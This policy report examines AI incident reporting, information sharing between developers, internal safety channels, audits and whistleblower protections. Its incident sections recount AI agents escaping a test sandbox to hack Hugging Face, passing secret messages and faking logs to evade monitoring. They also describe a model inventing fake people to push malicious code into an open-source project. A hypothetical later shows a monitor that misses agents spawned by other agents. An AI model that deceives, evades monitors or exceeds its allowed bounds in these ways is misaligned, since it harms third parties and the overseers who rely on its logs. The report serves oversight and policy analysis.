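California's list of who may later receive reports covers incident reports and reports from whistleblowers, whom the same law protects, but not the quarterly summaries, which only state staff with a specific need to know may read. Suppose a summary reveals that a company's unreleased model keeps evading its monitors, though nobody has been hurt. That may be the most useful warning the state ever receives, but the clause on sharing doesn't authorize officials to send it to the federal government. New York's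 version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), expressly lets the office share both incident reports and summaries.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls such limits confusing, because the federal government usually has to deal with threats to national security. It is right about the summaries, though a state might reasonably want a written promise of confidentiality first. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York could adopt this more easily than California, because New York's AI office is part of a financial regulator.

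### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came six months after SB 53 took effect. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The public record shows who found out, and how:

| 2026 | Who learned what | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents | Its own systems |
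| Mid-July | Hugging Face found an AI agent in its systems and began to contain it | Its own security team |
| July 16 | The public learned of the attack, but not whose model was responsible | Hugging Face's website |
| July 21 | The public learned that the models were OpenAI's | OpenAI's website |
| By July 28 | A software vendor learned of the flaw that had let the models out | Direct notice from OpenAI |
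| July 31 | Members of the House committee on homeland security asked for a briefing | A letter, ten days after the public disclosure |
| August 10 | California legislators learned that the state did not consider the attack reportable | A public hearing |
| August 26 | The public learned how the agents had worked together | A report by METR and Redwood Research |

None of the entries in the table is a legally required report. OpenAI wrote that it was notifying the owners of other accounts its models had used, working with outside investigators and briefing its own safety committee. Its posts do not mention a regulator. At the August hearing, an official from California's emergency office testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

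He was probably right, given how the law is written. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. It was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The hardest element to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk.

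Two weeks after the hearing, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. Faking logs is close to what "using deception to subvert monitoring" plainly means, so the case for a report was much stronger at the end of August than when the official testified, although the question about catastrophic risk remained. An incident report is supposed to reveal such facts, but under SB 53 a company can wait until it has them before deciding that it must report. New York's law is better because the deadline runs from when the company has "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, but it defines an incident the same way.

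OpenAI's first account was longer than anything SB 53 would have required, but outside experts still found it not detailed enough to be useful. The security company Penligent listed eight things OpenAI had not disclosed, including how the models got out and what they had accessed, as Fortune (2026) reported three days later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood posted his own 13-point list. An engineer at another AI company would have needed most of that information to judge whether the same thing could happen there. A week later OpenAI named the flawed software, a tool called Artifactory, which gave the tool's other users information they could act on.

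METR and Redwood filled many gaps, but they could examine only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. In a September letter citing *The New York Times*, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) said that the data covered a single week and that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in the same week as the letter. He said OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, and gave it until October 1 to answer 16 questions (TechSpot). In the House, the Office of Representative Casar complained in a letter that OpenAI had answered earlier questions without handing over the logs. Such a letter has no legal force unless a committee follows it with a subpoena.

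The attack has at least changed the politics. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend measures including broader incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), though a recommendation doesn't change what a company has to report. Two days after that deadline, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

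Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is unexpected, demonstrates advanced ability in a dangerous field, or shows that a safeguard failed. They would keep the first notice short and allow more time for the details. This trigger is better than the present one, but it would produce many more reports. The recipient would need staff who can tell a merely strange result from a serious one, and New York's office has only just begun to hire.

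### The British test

The second incident began days later at UK AISI, a government body. From July 25 to 28, agents it was testing took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The model invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code.

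The maintainer refused. Outsiders therefore saw part of the attack as it happened, but they could hardly have guessed that the stranger was an AI model in a British government test. UK AISI noticed on July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved, learned of the incident six days later. Before publishing its report, the institute also told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

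On a plain reading, none of the three laws required a report. UK AISI is not a developer, and Britain has no compulsory system for reporting AI incidents. Mythos 5 deceived strangers, not Anthropic, so the incident falls outside California's definition. The attack failed, so it caused none of the harms on the EU's list.

Yet the institute's voluntary report is more useful than a compulsory one would have been, because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. The institute ran the challenge 122 times, and agents broke the bounds of the test in 10 of those runs. This happened in one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%) and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21%). The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. One Mythos agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A "short and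 plain statement" would not have given readers enough detail to notice this problem.

The institute also disclosed its own mistakes. Nobody had watched the tests live, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. In October the AI Security Institute followed up with a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and what broader lessons follow.

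### Warnings between competitors

Neither OpenAI's account nor the institute's mentions the channel that AI companies set up for such warnings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse models, and dangerous capabilities.

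The Forum has published little about the information companies have shared through it. In the clearest example, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs of "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of theirs. All three lose money to distillation and none is embarrassed by reporting it, so this is weak evidence that a company would use the Forum to admit that its agents had escaped. Hugging Face, the victim in July, had not signed the agreement either, so it had no obvious way to ask all the frontier developers at once whether they recognized the attacker.

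Developers could answer such a question with little effort. A victim could post technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses it came from, and each developer could search its own logs for them. The Forum could offer this to any company, including non-members.

Fear of breaking antitrust law discourages companies from sharing more. The law forbids competitors to coordinate on prices or output, and a conversation about a dangerous capability can easily turn into one about whose release should wait. US authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A narrow exchange of jailbreaks and attackers' methods is probably legally safe, but an agreement to delay a product is much riskier, even for a good reason.

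The other worry is liability. A company that tells its rivals about a flaw gives them evidence of when it knew. If someone later uses that flaw to cause harm, the message could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

Companies' own promises do little to overcome these worries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most policies qualified important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Under Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, for example, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to tell governments and "may also consider" telling other organizations. It could keep that promise without telling anyone.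 Stelling and colleagues assessed only written policies, so some companies may share more than they promise, but nobody could hold them to doing so.

The leaders from industry, government and civil society who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important of the measures they considered.

The June 2026 executive order on AI testing also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse suits flaws like the one in Artifactory, because a vendor can repair it and other customers can install the repair. But no vendor can issue a patch that removes a tendency to fake logs from every model that has it.

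### Bank hackers and the law on sharing

Banks, power companies and hospitals share warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. President Clinton called for them in 1998, and the financial industry opened its center the next year. A bank that sees a new attack sends in the details, and the center can remove the bank's name and forward the warning to the other members. At many centers, the sender gives each message a color label that sets how far it may be shared. This works like originator control but takes only one word. Red means only the recipients may see the message, amber means they may share it with colleagues who need it, green means it may circulate in the wider community, and clear means anyone may read it.

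The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" under its conditions from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the sharing. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Indicators sent to the government are exempt from public-records requests, and regulators generally may not use them to punish the sender.

The protections have become unreliable. Congress let the law expire on September 30, 2025, revived it in November, and early in 2026 extended it only to September 30, 2026. Before relying on the protections, a company's lawyers have to check whether a further extension covers the date of the message.

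Legal protection has not been enough to keep information flowing either. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major federal contributor stopped sending them. A system for frontier AI would always depend on a few large contributors, so it could seem to work well until one of them left.

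The law also covers only part of AI safety, because it is limited to threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A stolen access key qualifies, and so would the traces of the attack on Hugging Face. A prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen probably does not, because the computer is working normally. Congress could add jailbreaks and dangerous model behavior to the law's definition of a threat.

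Anonymity is the feature of information-sharing centers that carries over least well to frontier AI companies, because there are so few companies. When a center with thousands of members reports that "a bank" was attacked, nobody can tell which bank it was. If the Frontier Model Forum reports that a member's agents escaped during a hacking test, each of the other five members can rule itself out and guess among the remaining companies, and news reports may reveal the source.

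### Confessing to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and works as follows:

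1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened. The form has a strip at the top for the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may telephone the person with questions.
3. They return the strip with a date stamp, as proof of filing, and keep no copy of the name.
4. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They put many of the other reports, without names, into a public database, and describe some in a monthly newsletter.

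The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who filed them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes, which NASA does not protect. When the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the penalty if the violation was unintentional, the person filed a report within 10 days, and the person had no violations in the previous five years.

The system has received more than two million reports. The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to file, and NASA's independence makes the promise believable. The low threshold probably matters just as much, because a pilot can report that something nearly went wrong without having to decide whether it amounts to a catastrophe. The newsletter also shows people that somebody reads their reports.

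American AI laws have mostly done the opposite, setting a high threshold for reporting and letting the recipient pass reports to the enforcer. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the state attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company lawyer who is unsure whether an event qualifies therefore has good reason to decide it doesn't. A legislature could instead have a body without enforcement powers collect reports of near misses, and rule out penalties for what a company reports promptly. It should keep penalties for concealment and serious harm, as aviation does.

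Some of NASA's success would be hard to repeat. Its waiver is valuable because the FAA can ground a pilot, whereas an AI company that has broken no rule gains nothing from immunity. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name is hard to trace, but only a handful of companies could have sent a report about an agent swarm. Pilots also describe equipment that everyone in the industry knows, while a useful report about a model may have to include its training method, which is a trade secret. NASA also warns that its reports cannot be used to measure how often something happens, because people choose what to send.

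### Signs that a channel is failing

At the August hearing, the chair of the California assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, the law covered none of these incidents.

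California's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027. The law requires only anonymous, combined information about the critical incidents the office has reviewed. If the total is zero, legislators will not be able to tell whether nothing happened, companies failed to report, or the definition of a critical incident excluded everything that happened. The office could help by also publishing how many submissions it received and how many it judged below the threshold.

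A recipient of incident reports can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing its list with someone else's. Suppose a regulator receives reports of 6 incidents in a year, while journalists and researchers find 10, and 3 are on both lists. The regulator heard about 3 of the 10 that others found, or 30%. If it also heard about 30% of all incidents, there were 20 in total (6 ÷ 0.3). The two lists together contain 13, so about 7 are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations in lakes the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because dramatic incidents are more likely to reach both lists.

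The recipient of a report can easily test whether it is too vague by showing it to an engineer at another company, with names removed if necessary, and asking what they would check or change because of it. If the answer is nothing, the report needs more detail. New York's office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, and it could base them on the questions OpenAI left open in July.

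The hardest failure for outsiders to see is when the office never forwards a report, because exemptions from public-records laws hide both the report and the failure to pass it on. The office can publish how many reports it forwarded and the median number of days that took, without revealing their contents. It can also run a drill once or twice a year, in which a company files an invented report, clearly labeled as an exercise, about a flaw that affects two other developers and a federal agency. The office would then check how many of the three were told, how long it took, and whether the information they received was specific enough to act on.

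## Moving safety information inside a company

A company can't report an incident that its lawyers and safety staff haven't heard about. The first person to see a safeguard fail may be an engineer on a project that most colleagues know nothing about.

### Why companies divide information

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Under a practice called "information tenting", its employees may see only the projects they have specific permission to see. Employees developing its o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, to make the model weights harder to steal.

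Rivalry was another motive. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Compartments can't prevent that kind of copying, which requires only access to the public product, but they make it harder for a departing employee to take away a training method, and they limit leaks to the press. The law requires companies with classified government contracts to apply need-to-know rules.

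City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system walls off even senior staff from one another, and that it has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. All three accounts rest on one Financial Times story with unnamed sources. They describe slower work but give no example of a safety team that missed a danger because of tenting, though such failures rarely come to light.

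There is a little more evidence about what safety information reaches directors. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that chief executive Sam Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The board's new chair replied that, according to an outside review, safety concerns did not drive the decision to dismiss Altman. That finding doesn't settle whether Toner's account of what directors knew is right.

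### The ordinary route

A few people need standing access to every compartment, though not to the training recipes: the head of safety, the head of security, the officer on duty for incidents and the chief internal auditor. A register could list each restricted project with its model's known dangerous capabilities, the safeguards in use, the date of the last test and the person responsible. The register would attract thieves, so it should leave out anything its readers don't need.

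Each restricted project should also include someone from the safety team, who can judge details that the register omits. That person shouldn't depend on the project's leader for a bonus or promotion.

Urgent findings should not have to go through the management chain. Suppose a finding must pass through four managers, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on without softening it. It reaches the top intact only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the engineer can also send it straight to the duty officer, and that route independently works 80% of the time, the chance that the finding gets through intact by at least one route is 88%. The duty officer needs the power to suspend a model or a permission for, say, 48 hours without the project leader's consent.

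A board needs a similar bypass, because executives normally choose what goes into its papers. Its safety committee could receive the original text of every serious finding, with management's reply in a separate document. It could also meet the head of safety and the chief auditor without other executives present. Employees also need to know that they may write to directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company gave him a formal warning after he sent directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information, and denied that it did so because he had raised concerns.

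As a legal minimum, California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the law. They must update the person who made a report every month, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, according to the text published by FindLaw. The quarterly rule can help reveal a pattern of complaints but is too slow for an emergency, because a report that arrives just after one meeting could wait three months for the next.

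### What an internal auditor must see

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, and they check whether its controls exist and work. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI asks each company to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks properly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how internal auditors could do this. They found little evidence that assurance at AI companies had yet moved beyond narrow technical questions to how the companies govern themselves.

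They sort information into four grades, taken from earlier work on outside compliance reviews:

| Grade | Examples | Sensitivity | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, safety policies | Low | Who is responsible, and what needs auditing |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Moderate | Whether the controls are well designed |
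| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Medium to high | Whether staff follow the controls in practice |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results, infrastructure details | Highest | Whether the model and its automated controls behave as the company claims |

Auditors use structural information, such as the organization chart, to plan all their other work. Refusing them this information therefore does more damage than refusing any other access, although it is the easiest access to grant. If a restricted project is missing from the chart, nobody will schedule an audit of it, so the chief auditor should at least know that every project exists.

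Losing operational information causes a different problem, because written procedures don't show whether engineers follow them when a deadline is close. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing, where audits of actual practice found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Technical access carries the greatest risk because a leak could include the model weights. An auditor can reduce the risk by working in a clean room or in monitored sessions that expire. If the company still refuses access, the auditor should explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion and offer only "limited assurance", so that the board knows to ask what the company withheld. An auditor who receives enough evidence can offer the stronger "reasonable assurance".

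Internal auditors already work inside the company's security perimeter, so they can see more than outside evaluators at less risk. But they are employees and may hesitate to criticize a founder who controls the company. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor can keep the most sensitive files inside the company, while the specialists add some independence.

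Internal audit is also slow. By one estimate, major model releases come roughly 110 days apart, so about three would happen between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Internal audit can show that the route for urgent findings works, but it can't replace it.

### When cleared staff know more than their managers

An employee with a security clearance may learn of a threat that their manager isn't allowed to hear about. The US rule in eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* partly addresses this by requiring a company that holds classified information to have a cleared senior management official who stays fully informed about its classified work and makes decisions based on classified threat reports. The official can't delegate accountability for the facility to a subordinate.

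Other executives and directors may remain uncleared. The government can let a company exclude them if its board formally resolves that they don't need the information and can't harm the company's performance of classified contracts. The criteria don't include whether the person decides when to release a commercial model, so a chief scientist could in principle qualify for exclusion while making decisions that a classified warning would change.

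In June 2026 a US official said that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool broke into almost all of those systems within hours. Anthropic declined to comment, and it isn't publicly known who at the company has seen the details. A manager without a security clearance who is deciding how tightly to restrict Mythos might have only the news story to go on, and a cleared colleague could not lawfully confirm it.

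Chief executives can also lack facts about how the military uses their companies' AI. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Iran. His statement doesn't show why he didn't know. Cleared employees may have known something they couldn't tell him, or the military may have told nobody at Anthropic.

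Anthropic has told an appeals court that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is running in classified military networks, Newsday reported. If so, its engineers would need the government's help to repair a fault there. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". The document doesn't explain how those researchers would tell uncleared colleagues about a fault that also affects the public product.

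A cleared employee can't solve this by hinting. Contractors must make cleared staff aware of the prohibition on discussing classified information improperly, under eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, and a pointed suggestion to "look at the water-pump prompts" could disclose the secret. The employee has several lawful options:

- Ask the originating agency for a tear line, ideally one that contains an instruction. "Require human approval before the model scans industrial controllers" may be enough for an engineer who never learns why.
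- Ask the agency to clear the manager who has to decide, or to give that person a one-time read-in.
- Take the matter to the cleared senior official, who may have the authority to act without explaining.

The last option works only if the company has prepared for it. The board could let that official pause a release for up to ten days without giving uncleared colleagues a reason, if the agency has approved the wording of the order. A power to give orders without explanation is easy to abuse, so a second cleared person should confirm each order and the board should hear how often the official uses the power. The company should also occasionally order pauses as drills, so that staff can't infer from a pause that a classified warning has arrived.

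### The right to warn

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

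The letter asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting them have failed.

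Companies have good reasons to resist that last request. An employee in one compartment may not know that another team has already fixed the fault. Attackers can use a working jailbreak as soon as it is published, and rivals who read a description of a training method can benefit from it indefinitely. If each employee may decide when the other routes have failed, a company can't promise a customer or a government that its secrets are safe. The letter itself says that trade secrets deserve protection. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee.

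These objections to publication are strong, but they are weak when applied to telling a regulator in confidence, because that exposes little to attackers or competitors. Legislators have mostly followed that distinction. SB 53 gave some employees an anonymous internal channel, with regular reports to directors, and protection when they go to the authorities. It did not create the independent body or protect disclosures to the public. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024.

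It is less clear whether employees now feel safe speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. People outside the company can't rule that out either, and staff deciding whether to speak up will notice this.

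### What the law protects

| | California's SB 53 | Main federal proposals | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still proposals in August 2026 | Applies to violations of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Staff responsible for critical safety risks; any employee who reports a violation of law | AI employees; the defense-bill version adds contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
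| What they may report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of law | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security; violations of law | Violations, which can include failing to manage severe risks |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | The company or the government | The company or the authorities; the public in narrow circumstances |

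SB 53 protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from "covered employees" and the risk meets the law's catastrophic threshold, such as more than 50 deaths. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, and that nobody can estimate the toll of a new kind of accident so precisely. "Covered employee" could mean a few safety specialists or nearly everyone who works on security. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) says late amendments narrowed the group. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities, generally fall outside it.

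The other ground for reporting is a violation of SB 53, which any employee may report. Large developers violate the law if they break their own published safety framework or make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore check for a violation by comparing what the company has published with what it does, without predicting how many people might die.

Retaliation is fairly easy to challenge in court. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The threat of a lawsuit matters more than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000 and trivial for a company of this size. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The office was hiring an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects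 whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both drop the catastrophic threshold, and the act would also bar contracts that force employees into private arbitration. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the new Congress meets in January 2027. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If a final version covered SB 53's whistleblower section, employees would lose that protection unless a federal law replaced it.

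SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, but non-disclosure agreements remain binding for most other purposes. The law doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. EU law goes further and can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

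None of these laws lets someone give classified information to an uncleared official. An ordinary state office has no right to read a classified report and nowhere to store it, so separate channels are necessary. An employee with a clearance can go to the inspector general of the agency concerned, or to the congressional intelligence committees through a special legal procedure. The eCFR also describes federal hotlines that contractors' staff may use without fear of reprisal, but these are for security violations and may not suit a warning about a model.

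### An engineer finds a failed safeguard

Maya, a hypothetical engineer at a large California developer, works on a restricted project. The company promises in its published safety framework that software monitors every action its internal AI agents take. She discovers that the monitor has missed 12,000 of 400,000 actions (3%) since an update nine days ago, because it doesn't track agents that other agents started.

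1. She records the time, the query she ran and the numbers on the company's own systems. She doesn't email the logs to herself, which could break her contract and give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss her.
2. She tells the project leader and the duty officer at the same time. For teams outside the project, she drafts a version without its name: "Our monitor misses agents that other agents start. Remove that permission until we have repaired it."
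3. The duty officer suspends the permission for 48 hours. An executive then restores it without a repair, to avoid delaying a training run. Maya sends the original finding and the executive's reason to the chief auditor and the chair of the board's safety committee.
4. After a week without an answer she uses the anonymous channel. It offers her little anonymity, because only six people know about the fault. SB 53 also doesn't require the company to show her report to the executive she accuses, but it doesn't clearly forbid that either. She includes her evidence, because "good faith" is enough to use the channel while protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause".
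5. She consults a lawyer in confidence, describing the fault without revealing how the company trains the model.
6. She reports to the attorney general that the company isn't following its published framework. As an employee she may do this whether or not she is "covered". She adds the possible catastrophic danger as a second ground, and says which records would confirm the 3% figure so that investigators can request them.
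7. If the company dismisses her, she asks a court for a temporary order against the retaliation while her case continues.

The law doesn't require Maya to finish the internal steps first, so if the agents were causing harm she could go to the authorities on the first day. If the project were classified, she would instead take the finding to the company's cleared security officer and the agency that owns the contract, and then to that agency's inspector general. She would need the agency's approval before sending even the two-sentence warning to other teams.
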